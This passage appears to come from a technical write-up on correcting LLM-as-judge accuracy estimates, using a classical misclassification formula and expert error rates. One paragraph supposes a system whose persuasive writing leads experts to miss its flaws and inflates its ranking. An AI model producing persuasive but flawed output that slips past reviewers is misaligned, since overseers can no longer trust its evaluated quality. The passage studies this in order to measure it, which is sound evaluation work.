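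Half of the outputs that the experts reject are then actually good. The judge accepts those, so it appears to miss half of the bad outputs, with a measured $c$ of 0.50 and an $s$ of 0.997. The classical correction changes the judge's accurate figure of 95% to (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.997 + 0.50 − 1) = 90.5%. Prediction-powered inference gives the same answer on average, and collecting more expert labels narrows the confidence interval without correcting the error.

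Biased labels can also reverse a ranking. Suppose experts overlook only 2% of system A's bad outputs because its flaws are easy to see, but 15% of system B's because B writes more persuasively. Experts then accept 60.8% of A's outputs and 61.8% of B's, although only 60% and 55% are actually good. A correction based on these labels will rank B first even if the judge ranked the two systems correctly.

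The classical formula can also correct the experts' labels if their error rates are known. In the example with random mistakes, (0.905 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) gives back 95%. But measuring those rates requires planted errors, machine-checked proofs, programs that reviewers can run, a much longer review of a small sample, or some other standard better than the experts' ordinary verdicts. The rates also have to come from outputs like the ones in question, because experts who catch most planted errors may still miss the errors a persuasive system makes.
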